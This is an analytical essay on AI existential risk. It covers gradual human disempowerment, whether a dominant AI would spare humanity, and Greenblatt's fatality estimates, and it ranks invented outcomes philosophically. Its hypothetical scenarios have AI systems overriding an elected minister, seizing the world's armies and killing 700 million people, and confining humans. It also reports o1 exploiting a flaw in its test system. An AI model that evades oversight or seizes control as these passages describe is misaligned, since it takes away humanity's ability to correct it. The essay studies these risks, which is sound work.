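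Governments also need people to enforce their orders. In August 1991, Soviet special forces refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within days. Automated troops would refuse such an order only if somebody had designed them to.

Elected politicians could also lose influence. Kulveit and colleagues expect them to ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and even what the existing law is.

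### Culture

Until now, a culture that stopped its members from working or raising children tended to die out. The Shakers, a Christian movement that forbade sex, had several thousand members in nineteenth-century America and have almost disappeared. If machines do the work, ideas that are bad for people could spread without weakening the economy that supports them. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a forum post otherwise sceptical of the argument, calls this a great point.

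AI could also change what people want. Suppose a company tests a thousand versions of an AI companion each week and keeps the one that users talk to longest. This test could select a version that suggests to lonely users that human friends are too demanding, even if no engineer wrote that advice.

*Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that the whole decline begins in culture, because people get from it the values they use to govern the economy and the state. It claims that recommendation algorithms have already radicalised politics and shifted elections, but the only work it cites for this dates from 2014. The evidence that the decline begins in culture is therefore thin, though culture may still make the decline harder to reverse.

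There is also reason to doubt that AI-made culture would turn people against their own interests. A commenter on the forum post notes that the court of Louis XVI read Voltaire, who mocked the aristocracy, because hardly anyone who flattered it was as witty. With advanced AI, wit may not be scarce. Even if people who want to keep human control could pay for only 1% of the AI systems that make films and articles, what those systems made might be about as entertaining as the rest.

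### How the losses feed one another

When humans lose influence in one system, they can lose it in others too. If a port replaces its workers with AI, the government gets more of its revenue from AI companies and pays more attention to their requests. It approves cheaper electricity for data centres, which makes it profitable to replace more workers. The companies also advertise the change as progress, and voters become less likely to object.

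Such a feedback loop does not have to end in total loss. Suppose people lose 10 of 100 points of influence, and each loss affects other systems in ways that cause a further loss half as large. The losses are then 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, for a total of 20. If each further loss is instead nine tenths of the one before, people eventually lose all 100 points. Whether people lose all their influence therefore depends on how strong the feedback is, which a list of plausible links cannot establish. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* similarly says that dependence on AI does not necessarily produce disempowerment.

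### A smaller share of a larger fortune

People can lose economic influence while getting richer. Suppose human-owned wealth and AI-run wealth start out equal, human-owned wealth grows by 3% a year and AI-run wealth by 10%, and no wealth is transferred between them. People then get richer every year, but their share of total wealth shrinks.

| Years | Human-owned wealth | AI-run wealth | Human share |
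|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 50% |
| 10 | 1.3 | 2.6 | 34% |
| 29 | 2.4 | 15.9 | 13% |
| 50 | 4.4 | 117 | 4% |
| 100 | 19 | 13,781 | 0.1% |

After 29 years, people are more than twice as rich but own only about 13% of all wealth. They can afford more of anything that factories can keep producing. But they will usually lose if they have to bid against AI-run companies for land.

The example assumes that people neither own the AI-run wealth nor have any say in its use. If they own it and can actually direct it, their share is 100% throughout. Without that control, they would still keep their half if they could invest their own wealth at 10%. The growth rates therefore matter less than who controls the fastest-growing part.

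A tax could stop the decline if people saved the money. If governments took half of the yearly gains on AI-run wealth and gave the money to people, who saved all of it, the human share would rise towards 71% and level off. If people spent the money instead, their share would still fall, to about 36% after 29 years. With a tax of only a tenth of the gains, all saved, the share would fall to about 14% and then level off.

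### Sudden and accumulating catastrophe

Slow change can also end in a sudden disaster. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes decisive risk, where one overwhelming event such as a takeover by a superintelligence ruins humanity's future, from accumulative risk, where many smaller harms build up and make a disaster possible.

In the accumulative case, different AI systems first cause local harms, such as fraud or job losses. The harms spread through connected parts of society and make one another worse. Society gradually loses its ability to correct them, until a shock it could once have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

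Her example is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, convincing fakes have made public debate almost impossible, and insecure household devices give hackers a way to attack power grids. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts power on three continents. Markets crash, riots break out, and governments are too distrustful and too busy with problems at home to help one another. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

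Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects. She replies that the modern world is far more connected, citing the worldwide effects of COVID-19. The pandemic shows that a shock can spread quickly, but most economies recovered within a few years, so it is poor evidence that a collapse would be permanent.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises both her account and Kulveit and colleagues' for assuming that AI advances without interruption while human influence declines. This is a bigger problem for her story of collapse than for Kulveit and colleagues' account, in which the power stays on. A blackout on three continents would also stop chip factories and data centres, and might give people time to regain control.

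The two accounts end differently, since gradual disempowerment might leave people safe and rich. But in both, a regulator that tested AI systems one at a time could approve every system and miss the danger. Kasirzadeh proposes separate bodies that monitor different sectors and share what they find, alongside central oversight of the most advanced AI.

### Can people simply own the AI?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that people would keep their economic power even without wages. If AI systems earn nothing for themselves, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If the systems do earn wages, competition between easily copied workers may push those wages down to the cost of running a computer. Governments could also tax AI income at more than 50%. On this view, wealth would become highly concentrated but stay in human hands.

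Kulveit replied in the comments that it would be hard to spread one's savings across an economy that is changing radically. Another commenter added that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI at the time. Kulveit also said that property is only as safe as the state that enforces it. The post's author answered that this is already true. But a worker who loses her savings can still earn a wage and go on strike, while someone who lives entirely on dividends has nothing else to bargain with.

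Formal ownership can also outlast real control. Kulveit's example is His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, the British tax authority. In the thirteenth century the king had a large say in customs duties and could spend the proceeds. Today the authority collects taxes in his name, but he decides neither what is taxed nor how the money is spent. Another commenter objected that kings did not lose this power quietly. The English executed Charles I and overthrew James II, and the French executed Louis XVI. Later British kings gave way more peacefully, with those examples in mind. The history is therefore weak evidence that rulers lose power without force, but it does show that they can keep their titles long after losing it.

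### Would anyone stay in charge?

The forum post's main doubt is whether the most powerful people would lose control too. A few dozen people lead the main AI companies and the governments of the United States and China. If AI is aligned, they can ask it for honest warnings and agree among themselves to stop. The post's guess is that everyone losing power despite aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

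Kulveit doubts that these leaders control their institutions even now. He thinks the head of a large company or state often serves it more than directs it. An AI that served the institution could leave the human officers with nothing to do but approve the AI's decisions. The post's author asks who would build such an AI, and why the officers would not change its goals once they saw what was happening.

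Leaders have strong reasons to keep that ability, so concentrated power seems the more likely result. Most people would have little influence either way, but a small group with real power could partly reverse the change by returning some of that power to voters, though it would have little reason to.

### Delegates and voters

Another proposal, which Kulveit and colleagues themselves recommend, is to give each person an AI delegate to negotiate for them. But *Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement*, a later essay by one of them, points out that companies and governments would also have delegates, and could afford better ones. A person can sometimes outwit a large company today because the company relies on human brains too. A tenant whose cheap assistant faces a landlord's much stronger system would probably lose that chance. A corporate landlord's many AI systems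 could also share one strategy, while millions of tenants' delegates each pursued something different.

Commenters on the essay are more hopeful. One suggests a parliament in which every citizen has an equally powerful AI representative and the government forbids stronger AIs outside it. Another expects AI delegates with shared values to coordinate much better than people do. The parliament would deal with unequal strength, but it would work only if the government wanted to keep its citizens powerful. The essay also concludes that such a government is what people need most.

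Voters could demand such a government. If a large majority cared enough about the problem, legislators would have reason to act, and a slow decline would give them time to learn what works. Christiano is less optimistic, because he expects people to sense that something is wrong without knowing what, which would leave reform movements badly directed. He also expects countries that slow down to fall behind economically and militarily. Voters have the best chance while governments still need their work and taxes, but that is also when the problem looks least urgent.

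Some groups that lost economic importance have fared much better than others. Most pensioners do no paid work, yet democracies usually protect their pensions, because pensioners vote and younger workers expect to grow old. In early nineteenth-century Britain, power looms took over the work of handloom weavers. Most weavers could not vote, and Parliament refused their pleas for a minimum wage. Votes help, but in both cases human workers still ran the rest of the economy, so neither case shows what happens when almost nobody's work is needed.

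### A stable outcome or a slow catastrophe

Whether a future like this is a catastrophe depends on whether people can still regain their influence. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* describes that influence on a scale from 0 to 1 and notes that a low score applies only to the present.

Suppose two countries both score 0.1. In one, AI systems make nearly every decision, but a court can still order a data centre to shut down, and human engineers can and do carry out the order. In the other, the court has the same legal power, but the only engineers who know how to shut one down retired twenty years ago. Life may be equally pleasant in both, but only people in the first can change course. A government could find out which kind of country it runs by occasionally overruling its AI advisers on something minor and checking whether anything changes.

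Stability also requires something to replace the influence that people lose. In the wealth example, the human share keeps falling towards zero, however comfortable people are, unless a tax provides them with money that they save. With such a tax, the share settles at a level they can keep. Political influence might work similarly if laws reserved certain decisions for people and provided for training enough of them to make those decisions well. Such laws would have to be passed early, while people could still enforce them.

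### Scenario: slow loss of influence

When humans lose influence slowly, they survive, perhaps comfortably, but decide less and less. Suppose a country of thirty million people pays every adult a dividend from a tax on AI companies. The dividend has risen every year for four decades. Hardly anyone has a job, and hospitals have no waiting lists. AI systems draft all of the roughly 4,000 laws that parliament passes each year.

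In one scenario, the water ministry's AI planning system proposes a reservoir to cool a group of data centres. It would flood a valley that is home to 6,000 people. They vote nine to one against it, and the minister agrees and signs an order to cancel it. The system that checks orders finds that hers conflicts with eleven supply contracts and returns it for revision. She signs four more versions, and each time her legal adviser, also an AI, politely tells her which clause is at fault. A judge hears the residents' appeal and, after reading a 900-page technical summary that she cannot check, rules against them.

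The water reaches the families' homes in November. Every family gets a larger house further up the hill, and a few of them admit that they prefer it. The minister keeps her post for another six years, but all she does is sign documents.

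## Whether a dominant AI would let humans live, and on what terms

The families from the flooded valley received larger houses, but they could not have forced the AI systems to build them. If AI became so strong that it would lose almost nothing in a war, the bargaining range would almost vanish. Everyone would then depend on the AI's choices as those families did, even for their survival.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), expect that a dominant AI would not let humans live. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), a statement that both men co-wrote, calls human extinction the expected outcome if researchers build superintelligence with anything like today's methods. Paul Christiano and Ryan Greenblatt also think an AI takeover would be terrible and might kill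 billions, but they give humanity a fair chance of surviving it. The two sides disagree mainly about what goals the AI would have.

### The price of sparing the Earth

An AI that wanted as much energy as possible might surround the Sun with solar collectors, an arrangement called a Dyson sphere. To keep the Earth alive, it would have to leave a gap. The Earth has a radius R of about 6,400 km, and by the time sunlight reaches it, the light has spread over a sphere whose radius D is about 150 million km. The Earth therefore intercepts this share of the Sun's output:

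πR² ÷ 4πD² = 6,400² ÷ (4 × 150,000,000²) ≈ 0.00000000045

That is about one part in 2.2 billion. Yudkowsky uses the same figure in MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), where he compares it to asking Bernard Arnault for $77 of his $170 billion fortune.

People's bodies need much less. At 100 watts each, eight billion people use 800 gigawatts, about one part in 200,000 of the sunlight reaching the Earth, though growing their food in fields takes far more.

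The AI might lose more from delay than from the sunlight it gives up. Factories that doubled in number every few weeks could overheat the planet long before the AI finished a Dyson sphere. In a comment on Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), Christiano guesses that keeping the Earth livable would slow the AI down by about a month. An AI that expects to use distant galaxies for ten billion years would lose about one part in 120 billion of that time.

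Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), also expects a short delay. He thinks preserving the Earth would probably take less than a billionth of the resources AIs will eventually control. Keeping people only as uploads might take about a trillionth.

### Why a low price may not help

Yudkowsky replies that an AI that cared nothing for people would not leave a gap in its solar collectors to let sunlight reach the Earth, because it would then have slightly less energy for the things it did want. He compares this to Bernard Arnault, who does not send $77 to strangers just because he can afford it.

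Yudkowsky accepts that Arnault would spend $77 on something he wanted, but says that whether he spends it depends almost entirely on whether he wants to. His essay therefore refutes the idea that people are safe because space is large. To conclude that humans would go extinct, he also needs the premise that the AI would not care about people, which he defends elsewhere.

The idea that space has room for everyone is still popular. Stock (2026), in *We're the best servants anyone could dream of!*, argues that AI works best in a cold vacuum and so has no reason to compete for a wet planet like the Earth. But an AI in space could still capture sunlight before it reached the Earth. Stock also expects people to be too useful as servants to discard. However, in his own sketch of how an AI could get rid of people, robots first learn to do everything that people do, which weakens this point.

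An AI might also be content with a few gigawatts and leave the rest for humans. Yudkowsky replies that companies would go on to build AIs that try harder, because those make more money. As an example of an AI trying hard, he cites a security test in which OpenAI's o1 model was supposed to break into a program, but the program had failed to start. The model found a flaw in the test system, started a new copy of the program and made it print the answer.

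This shows persistence at a task, which is different from wanting unlimited energy, since a system can work very hard towards a finite goal. But if there were many AIs, one with unlimited wants might be enough to doom people. It would keep growing after the others had stopped, unless they restrained it.

### Fuel and future rivals

Soares gives two more reasons why an indifferent AI would kill people. The first is that living things contain energy. He recalls, from a figure he hasn't checked in years, that burning the plants and animals on a square metre of land releases about ten times the energy that sunlight delivers there in a day. Even if the whole planet were that rich in life, the Sun emits more than the total energy from burning it all in a thousandth of a second. Christiano reasonably calls the gain a rounding error, although it would matter more to an early AI with only the Earth's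 resources.

The other reason a dominant AI might kill people is that, having built one superintelligence, they could build another that might seriously rival it. Soares thinks that killing people would be easier than watching them forever. Christiano answers that a very powerful AI could make the danger negligible with less than a trillionth of its resources, and another commenter suggests assigning several AI guards to each person.

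Both answers can be right, depending on whether the AI cares about humans. An indifferent AI would choose whichever method took fewer resources, which is probably killing people, while an AI that cared slightly would use the extra resources to guard them. So the argument about rivals, like the one about sunlight, implies extinction only if the AI does not care at all, or if guarding people is much harder than Christiano thinks.

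### Would an AI care slightly?

Christiano points out that people spend money on many things that matter to them only a little. A trillionth of the world's yearly income is about $100, and he thinks most societies would willingly spend far more than that to protect the environment, or to show respect to traditional gods they are fairly sure do not exist. He expects an AI's preferences to be similarly messy, and thinks it could easily have slight concern for the civilisation that created it.

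Even slight concern for humans would be enough for the AI to leave Earth its sunlight. If the AI valued human survival at a millionth of everything else, it would value that survival about 2,200 times as much as the sunlight it gave up.

Soares believes that making an AI care even slightly, in a way that lasts as the AI grows more capable, is almost as hard as aligning it completely. In his reply to Christiano, however, he calls it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about something like humans. He worries that the AI would then replace people with something it liked better. He compares this to nature lovers who preserve the wilderness but also redesign it so that no animal suffers. Dogs are another example, since people who liked having wolves around eventually bred them into Labradors.

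Christiano's case therefore depends on the AI caring about the people who already exist. Soares's depends on the AI either caring about nothing human or caring about something it could make with fewer resources or to a better design. One commenter gives a reason to expect concern for existing people, which is that an AI trained on human culture might learn to respect other beings' boundaries. Such an AI would leave existing humans alone but have no wish to create more.

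Current AI systems provide some evidence, but its value is disputed. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil discuss how well the mostly pleasant behaviour of today's systems predicts the way much stronger ones would treat people. This behaviour suggests that training can produce something that looks like concern. But no AI has yet been powerful enough to ignore everyone's wishes without risk to itself, so nobody has seen whether the apparent concern would last in one that was.

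An AI that did not care about people might still spare them to gain something from someone who did. Greenblatt suggests that it might meet aliens who would reward it for keeping humans alive. He also mentions acausal trade, in which two parties who can never communicate each do what the other wants because each predicts that the other will do the same. For example, an AI might spare people here because it expects a kind civilisation elsewhere to give something to AIs that do so.

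Soares finds some of the reasoning behind such trade confused, but thinks an AI might plausibly store records of people's brains and sell them to aliens. A reader of Greenblatt's post objects that the aliens would have to care about humans in particular, rather than being satisfied with a trillion other happy beings. Greenblatt replies in effect that the aliens would have to offer so little that a few interested ones would be enough. Nobody knows whether any exist, so this is a much weaker reason for hope than the AI itself caring about humans.

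### When slight concern would fail

Even an AI that cared slightly about people might let them die. Greenblatt gives impatience as one cause. If an AI valued each year 1% less than the one before, it would lose about one part in 1,200 of everything it valued by waiting a month, which is almost a million times one part in a billion. But an impatient AI would have less reason to take over and more reason to accept a deal. Another cause is neglect, since people and companies rarely get around to their smallest priorities, and an AI might not either.

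Competition between AIs is more worrying. Suppose two AIs have industries of equal size that double every month. If one pauses for a month to protect the oceans and the other does not, the first AI's share of the total falls from half to a third. It would have to care about people a great deal to accept that. If both paused, neither would lose ground, so human survival could depend on whether the AIs could make and keep an agreement.

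In 2023, Christiano considered conflict between powerful AIs the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. Soares expected such conflicts to be short, because he thought a single AI could quickly gain a decisive advantage. Soares is the more pessimistic of the two about AI, but short conflicts would be better for people.

### How many people would die

Greenblatt estimates that about half of all people would die if misaligned AIs took over, and that the chance of extinction would be about 25%. He defines a takeover as AIs seizing effectively all power by means other than deals with humans that the AIs largely keep. He counts a person as dead if an AI, without their informed consent, alters their mind so drastically that they become someone very different. People who agreed to be uploaded count as alive. Extinction means that the takeover leaves no living humans within 300 years.

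| Cause | Deaths short of extinction | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial growth | 25% chance that a large share of people die, including the cases of extinction | 15% |
| An AI that wants to kill or alter people | 8% chance of many deaths | 4% |
| The takeover itself | About 25% of people on average, if industry does not cause extinction | 5% |

The causes overlap, so the figures cannot simply be added. In the 75% of cases without extinction, Greenblatt expects about 35% of people to die, which averages to about 26% of humanity across all cases. Adding the 25% chance that everyone dies gives his total of about half.

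He calls the notes low-effort and the topic very speculative. In an earlier discussion under Soares's essay, he first put the chance that a takeover would kill more than 99% of people at 50%, then lowered it to about 20%.

The figure for industrial growth depends heavily on a guess about whether an AI would have any reason to keep people alive. Greenblatt thinks there is an 85% chance that it would have at least a slight reason, and a 20% chance that a slight reason would not be enough. People would then be safe from industry in 0.85 × 0.8 = 68% of takeovers, which he adjusts upwards because some AIs would care more or grow more slowly. The reader who doubted the aliens puts the chance of even slight concern at no more than 10% to 15%. With 15% in place of 85%, people would be safe in only 12% of takeovers. Most of the disagreement between Greenblatt and MIRI comes from this number, and nobody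 has a good way to measure it.

How many people die in the takeover itself depends on other factors. A weaker AI may have to kill more people, because it cannot otherwise be sure of winning or of staying in power. It might release a disease, or threaten cities and carry out the threats. Failed attempts by other AIs could also kill many people before one succeeded. But an AI that still needed human allies would have a reason to limit the killing. Slight concern for people would do little to prevent these deaths, because an AI that risked losing everything by holding back would be giving up far more than a billionth of what it stood to gain.

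All of Greenblatt's figures assume a takeover has happened. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, thinks the chance of a takeover would be about 50% if developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could, though he hopes the real chance is much lower. Multiplying that 50% by Greenblatt's 25% gives about a one in eight chance of extinction. According to Qubit's *Kánaán, világvége vagy totális diktatúra?* (2026), members of the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, put the chance that misaligned AI causes extinction at 10% to 30%, without assuming a takeover. So someone can think people would probably survive a takeover and still consider extinction a serious danger.

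### The terms of survival

Humans might survive but lose the Earth as it is now. Greenblatt notes that an AI that cared very slightly about humans might boil the oceans and keep people in a shelter, or scan their brains and run them as uploads. Some survivors' lives might be as bad as death, or worse. Soares does not rule out a small future for humanity in an alien zoo or on an asteroid turned into a computer. He would count many of these futures as death, so his disagreement with Greenblatt is partly about words.

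A commenter under Soares's essay points out that the AI would also need few resources to avoid confining humans or limiting them to primitive technology. That is true of living space and comfort. But the AI would still have to stop people from building a rival, so it would probably either restrict their computers or watch everyone who used one, which would leave them no secrets from the AI even if it gave them plenty of food and land.

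An AI would give people good terms only if it cared about them a great deal. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, proposes building this concern into AI. In an Arab News column, the political scientist Majid Rafizadeh describes Hinton's idea as giving AI "maternal instincts", so that it values people's well-being as a mother values her child's. The comparison fits because a mother is far more capable than her baby and still looks after it. Hinton accepts that AI will be much stronger than people and tries to supply the motive that Yudkowsky says is missing.

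It does not explain how to build that motive. Rafizadeh hopes that very high intelligence will produce kindness by itself, because the cleverest people he meets are often among the kindest. But those people grew up among others whose help they needed, so their kindness may come from that dependence and not from their intelligence. Maternal care is also a limited model for government, because most mothers want their children to grow up and make their own decisions, while an AI that cared for people permanently might keep deciding for them.

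Teslo (2026) makes a similar complaint about much of the AI industry's optimism in *Handing over humanity*. Someone who builds AI at a large company told her that rule by a benevolent AI was not his preferred outcome, but he saw no other option once superintelligence existed and thought it much better than everyone dying. People in San Francisco call this plan "handover". The blogger Scott Alexander defends a version in which people first become convinced that a godlike AI is fully aligned, then ask it to arrange the world as it sees fit.

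Teslo asks how anyone could establish that the AI was benevolent, and when most of humanity would get to consent. The first question is especially hard because an AI that was only waiting for power would have every reason to act benevolently until it got power. The question of consent would remain even if the AI were perfect.

Some leaders of AI companies reject the plan. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, did so after Axios reported that many people there favoured handing some decisions to superintelligent AI. In a statement that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Being Against Handoverism*, Amodei compares the case for government by AI to the old claim that autocrats decide better than democracies. Even if the claim were true, he writes, people should not sacrifice self-determination for efficiency. Elon Musk expects people to become "like pet Labradors", though he also supports technology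 that would strengthen human brains.

Mowshowitz agrees that handover is undesirable, but sees no workable alternative for the companies. He thinks every other plan, except not building superintelligence, is either worse or would soon fail. The same objection applies to Amodei, because if AI became strong enough to ignore elections, democratic control would last only as long as the AI accepted it.

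A benevolent AI might still let people govern themselves. It could forbid rival AIs and weapons of mass destruction but leave schools, taxes and marriage to elected governments, much as some islands run their own affairs while a larger state handles their defence. That would address much of Teslo's complaint about self-determination. But people under a dominant AI would have nobody else to turn to if it broke its word, whereas the islanders can appeal to courts and other countries.

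### Scenario: survival under AI rule

A dominant AI might let humans live on terms it sets. Suppose an AI takes control of the world's armies and power grids in nineteen days. About 700 million people die, most of them in the following winter, when there is no heating and hospitals run out of medicine. The AI then restores the power, apologises and moves most of its industry into space. It builds a ring of solar collectors around the Sun, with a gap that lets light reach the Earth.

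Two hundred years later, four billion people live comfortably on the southern continents. The AI has closed the north to them and does not explain what it is doing there. Elected councils run the schools and plan the bus routes. The AI forbids people to own any computer more powerful than a pocket calculator. When three students build a more powerful one in a cellar, small machines arrive within six minutes and take it apart without harming the students. The AI then moves the students to a pleasant island, where their families may visit them but which they may never leave.

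One July, an astronomer in Cape Town finds that sunlight has become 0.3% weaker. She asks the AI why, and it replies at once that the change is temporary. When she measures again the next July, the light has weakened by another 0.3%.

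## How mixed outcomes compare with utopia and extinction

The astronomer in Cape Town lives in comfort, but if sunlight keeps weakening by 0.3% a year, the Earth will lose a quarter of it within a century, and no human can stop that. Judging a future therefore requires asking how long its benefits will last and who could repair it, as well as how people live at a given time. The table compares the six scenarios with utopia and extinction.

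| Outcome | Who holds power | Harm to people | Who can repair it | Does it last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utopia | People, perhaps together with AI | Little | People | While their institutions work |
| Trade under law | Human and AI owners, under courts | Fraud, accidents, lost homes | Courts | While courts can enforce rulings against AI |
| Armed truce | Governments and an AI alliance | Hundreds of deaths in a dispute, and a risk of war | Both sides, by settlement | While neither side pulls far ahead |
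| Recurring crises | Governments and an AI network, under a treaty | Thousands of deaths in a crisis | Both sides, through the treaty | If crises become less dangerous |
| Slow loss of influence | Institutions that AI runs | Few deaths, but no say | Hardly anyone | Probably |
| Rise and collapse | AI, then the survivors | A shrinking population and famine | Survivors, over generations | The cycle repeats until AI can repair itself |
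| Survival under AI rule | One AI | 700 million deaths, then strict limits | The AI | While the AI wishes |
| Extinction | AI or nobody | Everyone dies | Nobody | Yes |

The trade under law, armed truce and recurring crises scenarios count as coexistence with conflict because people keep real bargaining power. AI rule is a catastrophe, and so is slow loss of influence if people can never regain what they lost. Rise and collapse is harder to classify. In that scenario, a famine kills 40 million of three billion people, or about 1.3%, while the earlier fall in population comes mostly from smaller families.

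### Lost potential

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord, like Bostrom, defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Extinction would destroy that potential, and so would a tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow. Bostrom also includes a civilisation that permanently stops developing, and one that masters every technology but makes poor use of it.

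On this view, the loss could be enormous even if everyone survived. If the Earth can support a billion people at a time for another billion years, and each lives for a century, 10 quadrillion more people could live. A future that permanently reached only a tenth of that value would lose the equivalent of 9 quadrillion lives, over a million times the number of people alive today.

The philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the smaller war, because the surviving 1% could rebuild civilisation. By this reasoning, rise and collapse is far better than extinction. It may also be better than a comfortable life under permanent AI rule, because the survivors of a collapse can still learn from it.

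### The people who will exist

Other philosophers think an outcome is bad only if it is bad for somebody. For example, a couple who decide not to have a child do not harm the child they might have had. On these person-affecting views, extinction is terrible because it kills eight billion people and ruins their plans, but the billions of future lives that never begin are not a further loss. A slow loss of human influence looks rather good on these views, since nearly everyone in that scenario is safe and rich.

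A strict version of this view has a problem with later generations, because different events lead to the births of different people. Someone born during a food crisis might never have existed if governments had not made a treaty with the AI network, since her parents might not have met. If her life is worth living, the treaty has not made her worse off, even if it was badly planned. One way to avoid this problem is to count the welfare of whoever will exist, without treating a larger population as better.

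Counting only people alive today gives a different result. The famine in the rise and collapse scenario comes after 150 years, so it harms none of them, while a takeover within their lifetimes could kill hundreds of millions of them. But this narrow view does not always favour caution. Suppose a person has 40 years left to live, and advanced AI has a 10% chance of killing her at once and a 90% chance of giving her 120 years instead. Her expected remaining life is 108 years if developers build it and 40 if they don't, so counting only years of life, she should want them to build it.

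### Self-government for its own sake

The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that a slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could change his mind. People under a dominant AI would be in the same position even if it never harmed them again. Anyone who values self-government for its own sake therefore has a reason to prefer an armed truce to a more comfortable future in which people's decisions have no effect.

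It is harder to judge how many deaths this freedom would justify. In the armed truce, a dispute every few years kills about three hundred people, roughly as many as die on the world's roads in two or three hours. Most societies accept that many deaths for things that matter much less than control over their future. But the truce could end in a war that kills billions, and even a small yearly chance of such a war might outweigh a great deal of freedom.

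People now have a collective power that the families in the valley lacked. Voters together can remove a government, whereas the families voted nine to one against the reservoir and lost their homes anyway. A defender of slow loss might reply that most people have little influence now, since one vote among thirty million almost never decides an election, but that is true only of a single voter.

The table ranks the six scenarios from 1 (best) to 6 (worst). The ranks are judgments about the scenarios as described, and they assume that slow loss and AI rule are permanent.

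| Scenario | Long-term potential | Welfare of everyone who will exist | Self-government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade under law | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Recurring crises | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Armed truce | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Rise and collapse | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| Slow loss of influence | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Survival under AI rule | 6 | 5 | 6 |

Slow loss changes rank the most, from first to fifth, because it gives people almost everything except control. Trade under law stays in the top half throughout, so it is the safest choice for someone unsure which view is right. Some of the other ranks are close. Under AI rule, for example, the elected councils that run the schools have more real control than the minister in the slow-loss scenario, but the AI could abolish the councils at any time.

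### Outcomes worse than extinction

Some futures might be worse than human extinction. Tegmark's zookeeper scenario, in which an AI keeps a few miserable humans alive, is a small-scale example. The risk of suffering on an astronomical scale is called an s-risk. For example, an AI might create billions of digital minds and torment them to force a concession from a rival that cares about them. Conflict between powerful AIs could therefore lead to outcomes worse than extinction, especially if they carry out their threats.

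How bad a mixed outcome is depends on how much weight suffering gets relative to happiness. Suppose there are a trillion minds, of which 990 billion are happy and ten billion are in agony. If one life of agony outweighs more than 99 happy ones, an empty universe would be better. Someone who gave suffering that much weight might prefer extinction to a long armed truce in which either side could threaten to cause such agony, even if the truce was usually peaceful.

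The comparison also changes if AI systems have interests. The nine tenths of systems that stop in the collapse scenario might then be victims of the disaster as well as its cause. Sanctions in a recurring crisis could harm thousands of AI copies that had done nothing wrong. An apparent utopia in which humans live well on the work of miserable AI systems would be terrible, and if those systems outnumbered humans a thousand to one, human comfort would barely affect total welfare. Trade under law compares well when AI interests count, because the AI systems can own property and go to court.

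Bostrom's definition of existential risk covers all intelligent life that began on Earth, so the AI's own future counts too. Losing human control might not destroy most of the future's potential if the ruling AI filled the galaxies with minds whose lives were worth living, but it would if the AI filled them with paperclips. Nobody knows whether AI systems can be happy or suffer, and an AI that wanted more resources would have a reason to claim that it could.

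### The argument of "Better Futures"

If the future could be vastly better than the present, survival is only part of what matters. In *Introducing Better Futures* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill distinguishes Surviving, the probability of avoiding a future worth almost nothing, from Flourishing, the value of the future if we survive, as a share of the best that people could feasibly achieve. Extinction and permanent disempowerment both count as failures to survive. A supplement, Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), multiplies the two to estimate the expected value of the future.

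In MacAskill's example, survival is 80% likely and a surviving future reaches 10% of its possible value, so the future's expected value is 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 of the maximum. Making survival certain would raise this to 0.1, a gain of 0.02. Making every surviving future as good as possible would raise it to 0.8, a gain of 0.72, or 36 times as much. Raising the value of surviving futures from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as making survival certain.

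If S is the chance of survival and F the value of a surviving future, the general formula for the ratio is

S/(1 − S) × (1 − F)/F

In the example, this is 4 × 9. The first three rows of the table are MacAskill's own, and the others use different assumptions.

| Chance of survival | Value if humanity survives | Shortfall in value compared with risk of not surviving |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 36 times |
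| 95% | 5% | 361 times |
| 99% | 1% | 9,801 times |
| 50% | 10% | 9 times |
| 80% | 50% | 4 times |
| 80% | 90% | 0.44 times |

The result depends heavily on F, which MacAskill sets low because he thinks the best feasible futures are far better than anything people usually imagine. On his scale, a society like ours without its worst faults, and with plenty of what people now want, might be only slightly better than the present. Someone who thinks such a society is already 90% as good as a future can be would use the last row, where the risk of not surviving matters more than twice as much as the shortfall.

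MacAskill thinks the strongest argument against his view is that the far future is hard to improve, and he claims only that Flourishing is roughly as important to work on as Surviving. Cutting the risk of not surviving by one percentage point would be worth the same as raising Flourishing from 10% to 10.125%. It is hard to know whether anyone can bring about even this seemingly small improvement on purpose. His suggestions include preventing a small group from seizing power, giving advanced AI good values, and making careful decisions about space and the rights of digital beings.

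He also accepts that people have special obligations to those alive now, and that these obligations generally favour survival. A government that let its citizens face a preventable pandemic to improve life in a million years would fail in its most basic duty, even if the calculated benefits outweighed the harms.

Another objection is that extinction removes any chance for people to improve the future later. MacAskill answers that a flourishing future is a narrow target that later generations are unlikely to hit by themselves. He adds that a world which only just avoids catastrophe is probably badly coordinated, so saving it is worth less than it seems. That is plausible, but a badly coordinated world would also be harder to improve.

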